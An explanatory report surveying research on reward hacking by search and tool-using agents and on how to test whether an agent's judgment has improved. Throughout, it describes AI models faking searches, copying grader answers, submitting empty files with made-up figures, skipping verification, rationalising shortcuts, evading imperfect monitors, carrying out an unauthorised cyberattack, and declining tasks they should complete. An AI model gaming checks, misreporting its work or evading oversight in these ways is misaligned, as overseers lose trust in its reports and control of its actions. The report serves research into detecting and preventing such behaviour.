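The observed cases in the table come from research experiments, most of which used small models. A similar behaviour has also appeared in a widely used product.

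### A calculator presented as a search

In some ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as a new form of reward hacking. According to OpenAI's 2026 summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the researchers tracked across several GPT-5 models.

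The most likely explanation is that training rewarded the model for using the browser without checking what it used the browser for. Arithmetic is about the easiest use of the browser, because it always returns a result and leaves nothing to read. If B guesses "Corran" on the bridge question and also enters "1946 − 1931" in the browser, a bonus of 0.1 per search call raises its reward from 1.0 to 1.1, although it has learned nothing about the bridges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that it also let the model avoid citing a source.

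Later models still do this. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. A related behaviour, misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000. These rates are approximate because they come from a language model that read each response and its reasoning. They also don't show what caused the increases, which may be unrelated to the reward that first produced calculator hacking.

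### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

A reward with several parts gives an agent more ways to raise the total. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this problem in a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose reward had five components. Verma calls the failure of the additive version a "linear-reward collapse" and treats it as reward hacking. The guide also mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

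An agent's reward can rise while its answers get worse. Suppose the reward is the average of five scores, one for a correct answer and four for easier things, such as a valid format and a citation. At first, the agent answers half the questions correctly and averages 0.4 on each of the other scores, for a reward of 0.42. Later it answers only 30% correctly but averages 0.9 on each of the others, which raises the reward to 0.78. A developer who tracks only the overall reward would think the agent had improved.

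Verma's remedy was to make the other rewards depend on correctness, which is a trust gate with the answer as its anchor. In the example, once the easy parts average 0.9, losing 20 points of accuracy costs the agent only 0.04 under the sum. If the whole reward counts only when the answer is right, the same loss costs 0.18. Verma's gate takes its shape from a function called Swish or SiLU,

$$\text{swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

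which stays close to zero for very low inputs and rises almost in a straight line for high ones. A gate with this shape can release the other rewards gradually as the answer improves, so a nearly right answer doesn't lose everything at a fixed threshold.

Removing the extra rewards was no solution, because they prevented one kind of gaming even though they caused another. Verma reports that the agent spammed tool calls when nothing in the reward addressed its behaviour, and that training on F1 alone collapsed while training on several rewards did not.

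This is one practitioner's small-scale work, done on one or a few GPUs. Verma also found that the ranking of models changed when a 36-question test was expanded to 500 questions. The runs are good evidence that these failures occur, but they don't establish how common the failures are or how well the gate would work elsewhere.

### Skipped verification steps

Agents also skip checks that nobody enforces. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often this happens in thirteen models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python on four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up code, and reconstructing damaged records. Each had six steps, and the later steps included tests on hidden data. The instructions never mentioned monitoring.

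One program outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and another examined the log of everything the agent had read, written or run. This let Thaman score correctness and exploitation separately, so an attempt could count as both correct and exploitative.

The log tasks are the closest to a search for evidence. In one, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, found one containing the grader's correct answers, and copied them out in two calls. Its answer was correct, but it had not examined the log.

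In a data task, the agent had to train a model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions and inferred that it never opens the model file. It then submitted an empty model file and made-up performance figures. Thaman calls this sequence manipulation, which also includes skipping required verification steps and faking signs that a step is complete. It accounted for 31% of exploits, more than any other kind. Another 24% involved taking answers from nearby files, as o3 did.

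Each task had a standard version and a harder one. The harder version kept the same shortcuts but required more honest work, a median of 23 tool calls in successful honest attempts instead of 12. These are the exploit rates for some of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
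| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on harder tasks for all thirteen models, including those that never took a shortcut on the standard ones. So an agent that takes no shortcuts on easy questions may still take them when the evidence is hard to find.

Agents also took shortcuts more often when they had to complete several steps in a row, with a sharp jump at five steps. An agent can check its own results in the first four steps, for example by seeing whether two counts agree. The fifth step is the first that the grader tests on data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't tell whether its honest work is good enough. Search agents usually can't tell, because they seldom learn during an attempt whether a source is right.

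The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and the same original training, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero almost entirely by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. R1-Zero took shortcuts far more often in all four families. Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, but the comparison can't confirm this because the models differ in everything that happened after their original training. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for answers, not for evidence.

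Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in individual families, which are hard to reconcile with the sample size. Ten attempts at a six-step family make 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models, but small differences among the models with the lowest rates mean very little.

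### Answers that convince without informing

If a judge scores how convincing an answer is, the agent can raise its score by improving the presentation without improving the evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which rewarding models for changing a receiver's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. The reward favoured whichever strategies changed beliefs most, whether or not they were acceptable. Some of the resulting fabrication was deceptive, and some was hallucination, in which the model made false statements without any apparent intent to mislead.

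A judge that reads only the evidence an agent selects, like SmartSnap's, creates a milder version of the same incentive, because a selective quotation may convince it more easily than a complete one. The persuasion experiment makes the old worry about cherry-picked references more plausible, though it doesn't show that search agents learn to cherry-pick.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

In all these cases, the agent found a way to exploit a particular reward. Training may also teach a model a more general habit of working out what its grader will reward and doing that, whatever the task. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains how it differs from reward hacking. In a well-known case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles because this scored points. That was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking,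 because the agent had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking its test results, then does the work honestly because it decides the grader would notice.

The distinction matters for evidence rewards because reward-seeking can go undetected. A model that researches the bridges thoroughly because it expects the grader to check would leave the same record as attempt A. It might research much less when it expects no check or thinks the grader prefers short answers.

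Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The method works like this:

1. A language model writes thousands of realistic documents, such as memos and news articles, about an invented world. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
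2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want, but not how any model behaves, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
3. Both copies attempt the same tasks. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently in the direction that the grader prefers.

The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. When the researchers changed models' beliefs about what one party wanted at a time, the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then adopt the grader's preference because it thought users shared it.

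If $R_1$ is how often a behaviour occurs when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it occurs when the preferences are reversed, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

This is a difference in log-odds, which can still show a change when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) and confirmed that the method identified the right party.

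They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Δ |
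|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version sided with the grader in both conditions, so its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader on neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, also rose during training. Its tendency to prefer one of the other parties over another changed comparatively little.

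Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues took a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests and gave it different tasks. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. This is the most direct evidence so far that exploiting one reward can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

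These results come from coding tasks, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. A search agent trained on citations might behave differently, especially if its training contained few clues about how the grader worked.

The effect may not appear in every model either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Perhaps its training was too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or perhaps the o3 result depends on something specific to that run, but we can't tell which from one failed replication on a different model.

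### Why training might spread these habits

A habit can spread during training even if no reward measures it. The researchers behind *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation states that the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with success:

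$$\Delta\bar{z} \propto \text{Cov}(\hat{A}, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{A}$ is the attempt's advantage.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts are right, with an advantage of +1, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −1. The sentence "I have verified this against several sources" appears in 60% of the right attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. The covariance between the sentence's appearance and the advantage is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Because this is positive, training makes the sentence more common. The sentence may at first be a fair sign of careful work, but training reinforces the sentence itself, so the agent may begin to write it when it has verified nothing.

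The researchers tested the idea on a very simple policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and they varied the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, closely matching the equation. A trait that no action showed couldn't spread, however useful it might have been.

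Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of accounting into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause it. A developer who saw an agent citing more and more pages could, in principle, use it to ask which part of the training was responsible. Researchers can use the framework to measure and compare explanations, but it doesn't by itself show that evidence rewards produce reward-seeking.

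*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to predict when training will favor reward-seeking. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while reasoning about what the grader rewards can help in every kind. If training covers fifty kinds of task, each narrow trick applies to only about 2% of the questions. In the toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when the starting model hardly ever reasons about the grader. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

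If correct, this prediction would be a problem for designers of evidence rewards, because varied training is also the usual way to stop an agent from relying on narrow tricks. It is still a hypothesis from a simplified model, and it assumes that reasoning about the grader helps across tasks. Such reasoning has little advantage over doing the research when the grader checks the evidence accurately.

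### Finding reasons to skip a check

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons towards a conclusion because it leads to more reward. Baum's analysis starts from the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack although it appeared to understand its safety instructions.

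The argument concerns agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. In its simplest form, breaking the rule pays if

$$g > p\,c$$

where $g$ is the extra reward that breaking it brings, $p$ is the chance that the monitor notices, and $c$ is the penalty. Say a rule requires a search agent to open every page it cites. Ignoring the rule lets the agent finish more questions in time, which is worth 0.10 on average, and the penalty is 0.5. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rule costs only 0.05, so training favours it. The rule holds only while the monitor catches more than one in five. Baum warns that further training can also improve the agent's ability to evade the monitor, which lowers $p$ and makes violations pay again.

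The same incentive can shape the agent's reasoning even if nobody scores it. Suppose an agent writes "the search summary is reliable enough", skips the page, and earns a high reward. Because GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, it reinforces both the excuse and the decision to skip. An honest remark that the page still needs checking would be followed by more work and, under these assumptions, a lower reward.

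Baum predicts this from the incentives, not from observation, but Thaman's benchmark provides some suggestive evidence. Among the models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, and many of these justifications presented the shortcut as ordinary good sense. In the case of the empty model file, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote that it should prioritise a valid submission because time was short. Such remarks fit Baum's account, but they don't show that reinforcement learning taught the model to make them.

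Motivated reasoning can also pass from one model to another. koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started with a 9-billion-parameter model that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Other models trained on its written reasoning and answers also began to rationalise breaking a rule that required the safe option, in some cases even when their training examples contained no rule to break. The effect appeared in models from three families.

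Developers of search agents often begin with the same kind of imitation. Chen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned MedAgent-R1 on thousands of successful attempts. Developers usually filter the examples for right answers or good citations. If bad reasoning habits transfer in the same way for search, they could pass through such a filter because the examples would look fine. However, the teacher in the transfer experiment was an extreme case, and the task was a choice between gambles.

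### Can developers find and patch the gaming?

Developers can prevent many of these exploits once they know about them. Thaman reran the benchmark after closing off the easiest shortcuts, with changes including randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the files used for grading, and removing access to files that the task didn't need. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). The agent that had copied the log records solved the task honestly when it could no longer reach the answer file. So the models took at least some of the shortcuts for convenience and could do the work without them.

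Better rewards help too. Trust-anchored gating recovered most of the accuracy that models lost when trained on a reward that added correctness and brevity together. In the persuasion experiments, combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a redesigned reward made models, including smaller ones, both better aligned and more persuasive. This suggests that honest methods needn't be less effective, even where the original reward favoured dishonest ones.

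Developers can also look for kinds of gaming that nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response, and had a new model write a replacement. A program then searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied this method to GPT-5.1 after the fact, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI adds that the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

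OpenAI added calculator hacking to its pre-release checks for GPT-5.4 but still failed to predict how common it would be. The company concluded in its system card, based on the checks as a whole, that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. After release, calculator hacking was about three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Even an improved forecast, which the researchers made before looking at the results, put it at 1.7 per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the real rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, and they expect to reduce those differences.

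Patches also tend to remove opportunities without changing what the model is inclined to do. Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler exploits and defences to need continual development. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking models are difficult to correct with the usual fix for a bad proxy, which is to add training examples where following the proxy scores low. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on those examples too, so training has nothing to penalise. More generally, penalising bad reasoning that a monitor can see may teach a model to hide it.

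Evidence rewards are probably harder to patch than the tasks in Thaman's benchmark, where a program could recompute every correct result. Calculator hacking was also relatively easy to recognise, because a sum typed into a browser is not a search. But an agent that settles on the Corran Bridge first and then collects pages that support that answer would run real searches and cite real pages, so a developer who read the whole record might find nothing to fix.

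## How can one test whether judgment has improved?

An agent's judgment has improved if it gets better at one or more of these without getting worse at the others:

- It answers more questions correctly from the same evidence.
- Its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Unreliable sources change its answer less often.
- It declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient, and only then.

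A rising training reward doesn't show that judgment has improved. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask the user a question or say it can't help. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so its mistakes became much harder to spot.

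Counts of citations and searches are poor tests of judgment. An agent can add citations by citing copies of one source, and extra searches can make it worse at declining unanswerable questions. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, it declined fewer and fewer such questions.

### The same evidence for every agent

Sin and colleagues compared answers that agents gave at the same level of evidence. A simpler way to hold evidence fixed is to give it to the model directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 research tasks that require an agent to combine several records, for example to find which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks by searching. For each task, the researchers then added one page that stated a wrong answer, and the model solved 12. When they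 gave it all the records and the false page directly, it solved 91.

Most of the damage therefore came from what the agent collected before it stopped. Training that only made it search longer might fix much of this without changing how it weighs evidence, so a test of judgment has to give the model the same pages before and after training.

The test also has to record the model's own verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a 9-billion-parameter fact-checker on 293 claims, using small collections of pages in which the evidence was easy to find. It wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but a program that checks verdicts overturned it. A researcher who looked only at the final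 labels would blame the model or the search for errors that the checking program introduced.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The Brier score, used earlier as a reward for an agent that reads X-rays, is the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the score is averaged over many answers, and a lower average is better.

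If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$ and the agent states a confidence of $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

so the agent does best by stating $q=p$. The second term depends only on how uncertain the answer really is.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, usually into ten bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each:

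$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k-\text{confidence}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $k$. ECE can be perfect even if the confidence is no use to anyone. Take the hundred two-way questions from the first section, of which the search engine can settle forty. An agent that researches those and guesses the rest gets about 70 right. It could report its confidence in several ways:

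| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on the forty, 50% on the guesses | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on everything | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The agent in the second row has a perfect ECE, but a user can't tell which answers it researched and which it guessed. Researchers should therefore report ECE alongside accuracy and at least one of the other two measures.

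Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, used a 3-billion-parameter model to test how tools affect confidence. They compared the model without tools, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning with that tool, and looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. The mean stated confidence on these wrong answers was:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool and reinforcement learning |
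|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, while a code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that failed code produces an error message, while a search engine returns pages whether or not they answer the question. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason for confidence. This explanation is plausible, but they tested the two tools on different subjects, which could explain part of the difference.

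They then trained search agents to state a confidence $q$ with each answer and added a Brier penalty to the answer reward $Y$:

$$R = Y-\lambda(q-Y)^2$$

A third version kept right and wrong answers apart. A right answer always earned at least 1, plus a bonus for confidence, and a wrong answer earned at most 0, minus a penalty for confidence. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, and on SimpleQA-Verified, which was not:

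| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | Accuracy, SimpleQA-Verified | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Right and wrong kept apart | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The full Brier penalty (λ = 1) gave the best calibration but halved accuracy on Natural Questions, which Xuan and colleagues regard as reward hacking. This may be because the agent has little reason to attempt hard questions when it can give a wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. With λ = 1, an agent that states its true chance $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p^2$. Raising that chance from 0 to 10% on a hard question therefore adds only 0.01 to the average reward, compared with 0.07 when λ is 1/3.

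The third reward avoided this. AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the agent hadn't simply lowered its confidence everywhere, though an ECE of 0.303 is still poor.

### False and manipulative sources

Researchers measure resistance to a false page by running each question with and without it. Conditional deference is how often the agent gives the false answer when the page is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the page. Across three runs of *DRNOISE*, adding the false page lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, and its conditional deference was 80.4%. The agent also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

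Tests before and after training have to use the same prompt, because a change in the prompt can itself greatly change the results. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of tasks solved from 12 to 28, and an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built small invented internets, which largely prevents agents from answering from memory. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. Several articles support each true claim, while the false claim usually appears only once, so an agent could do well just by counting sources.

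In the *EchoSpec* tests, up to eight pages repeat a false claim and one primary source gives the truth, so an agent that counts sources would fail. The researchers also ran a version in which the eight pages repeat the *true* answer in the same wording. Accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57%, although the agents were still following repetition. Higher accuracy when the repeated claim happens to be true is therefore weak evidence of judgment.

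With eight false pages, training with the EchoSpec method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's conditional deference from 58.8% to 28.9%. Its accuracy in that setting was still only 16.7%, because resisting a false answer is easier than finding the right one. Deference can also be low because an agent rarely answers. MADAM-RAG, an existing defence, had 7.4% deference with one false page, but it declined to answer 76% of questions even when there were no false pages.

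*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation more directly. An agent chooses an option for a user, such as a financial product, using material that includes fabricated endorsements or false urgency. One score records whether the agent chose the option that the clean evidence supports. Another, faithfulness, measures how well the clean evidence supports each reason the agent gives. In training, a correct decision earned 0.5 with unsupported reasons and 1 with fully supported ones, while a wrong decision earned at most −0.5.

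| Model | Correct decisions, before and after | Faithfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% → 65.7% | 62.0% → 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% → 71.3% | 70.6% → 98.6% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% → 80.5% | 46.3% → 95.4% |

Both scores improved, but the trained Llama model still chose wrongly 29% of the time, even though nearly all its reasons had support. A single score for grounding would not have shown this. Part of the rise in faithfulness came from giving fewer reasons, although Huang and colleagues also found better selection of evidence among correct decisions. Prompting the untrained Qwen3-4B to reason about loyalty produced more correct decisions (73.2%) than training it did.

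### Questions whose evidence is missing

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran 557 questions with and without the Wikipedia articles that answer them. When the articles are removed, an agent can decline, answer wrongly or answer correctly from memory. The table shows the results as percentages for the 257 questions from Natural Questions. The last column comes from a version in which the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable.

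| Agent | Declined | Wrong | Right from memory | Declined after the tool's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 79.0 | 4.3 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 2.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because string matching misses some correct answers. Qwen3-8B's jump from 15.2% to 90.7% shows that it follows a clear message, but does not show whether it can recognise useless pages. A test of judgment should therefore include the irrelevant results that the tool usually returns.

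Opus 5.5 was right from memory on 41.6% of these questions, so answering without evidence isn't always an error of judgment. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does not count verdicts given without evidence as clear errors. Questions about invented topics avoid this problem because a model can't have memorized the answers.

Removing evidence also affects actions. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers hid one decisive record from tool-using agents, which still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of episodes.

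An agent that always declines would pass every test of this kind, so each question needs a matching version with its evidence intact. The 7-billion-parameter EchoSpec agent declined 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with intact evidence, a difference of only about ten points. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) pairs tasks in which the agent should act with near-identical ones in which it should not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 30.8% of the tasks it should have completed, even when it could recover the missing evidence.

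One way to combine both errors is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

On the hundred two-way questions, the careful agent that answers forty and declines sixty scores 40. The agent that guesses on those sixty scores 70 − 30λ, so the careful agent scores higher if λ is above 1.

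### Different judges, tools and topics

If a language model supplied the training reward, a different one should score the test. Suppose the training judge accepts any citation that includes the page's title. An agent like D would learn to add titles, and the same judge would then score the agent's claims as supported. The gains that Tamo and colleagues reported shrank when a second model did the scoring, which may reflect this problem.

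Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge in training and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge in testing. Because judges from one family may share errors, they also rescored the results with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked the models in the same order. Human ratings of 60 examples correlated strongly with the judge's faithfulness scores (0.93). When the right answer is a short string, as with the bridges, a program can check it without a judge.

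Tests should include tools and topics the agent hasn't seen, because it can learn quirks of its training material. In *EchoSpec*, the true and false pages were meant to read alike, but a simple word-based classifier could tell them apart somewhat better than chance. The trained agent's deference stayed between 25% and 29% with two search engines it had never used, which suggests that it hadn't just adapted to one engine's rankings.

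### A protocol for the bridge question

A researcher could write 400 questions about pairs of invented bridges and put pages about the bridges in a private search index. The researcher would need to compare an untrained model, one trained on answers alone and one trained with the evidence reward, repeating each type of training several times. All the models should get the same prompt, with instructions to state their confidence and the option to answer "cannot tell". Neither the topic nor the search engine should appear in training.

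The first two tests supply the evidence from the four attempts and allow no further searching. In the others, the agent searches freely:

| Evidence | Sound response | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The two pages that A and C found | Corran | Alder, from misreading 1946, as often as before training |
| Nothing (B) or irrelevant results (D) | Cannot tell | An answer with confidence well above 50% |
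| The Corran page altered to give 1938 | Alder | Corran, citing the altered page |
| The original pages plus eight unsourced pages giving 1938 | Corran | Alder, citing the copies as independent sources |
| The Corran page deleted | Cannot tell | Declining no more often than when the page is there |

The researcher then compares accuracy, Brier score, deference and the two rates of declining. With 400 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points in accuracy between two agents, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that one agent is more accurate.

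The agent would be gaming the evidence reward if that reward rose while the agent did no better on any of these tests than the one trained on answers alone. The clearest single sign would be an agent that earns full marks for its citations and still answers "Corran" when the page it cites says 1938. It wouldn't be gaming if the agent found the Corran page more often but misread it as often as before, because it would have improved at searching without improving its judgment.
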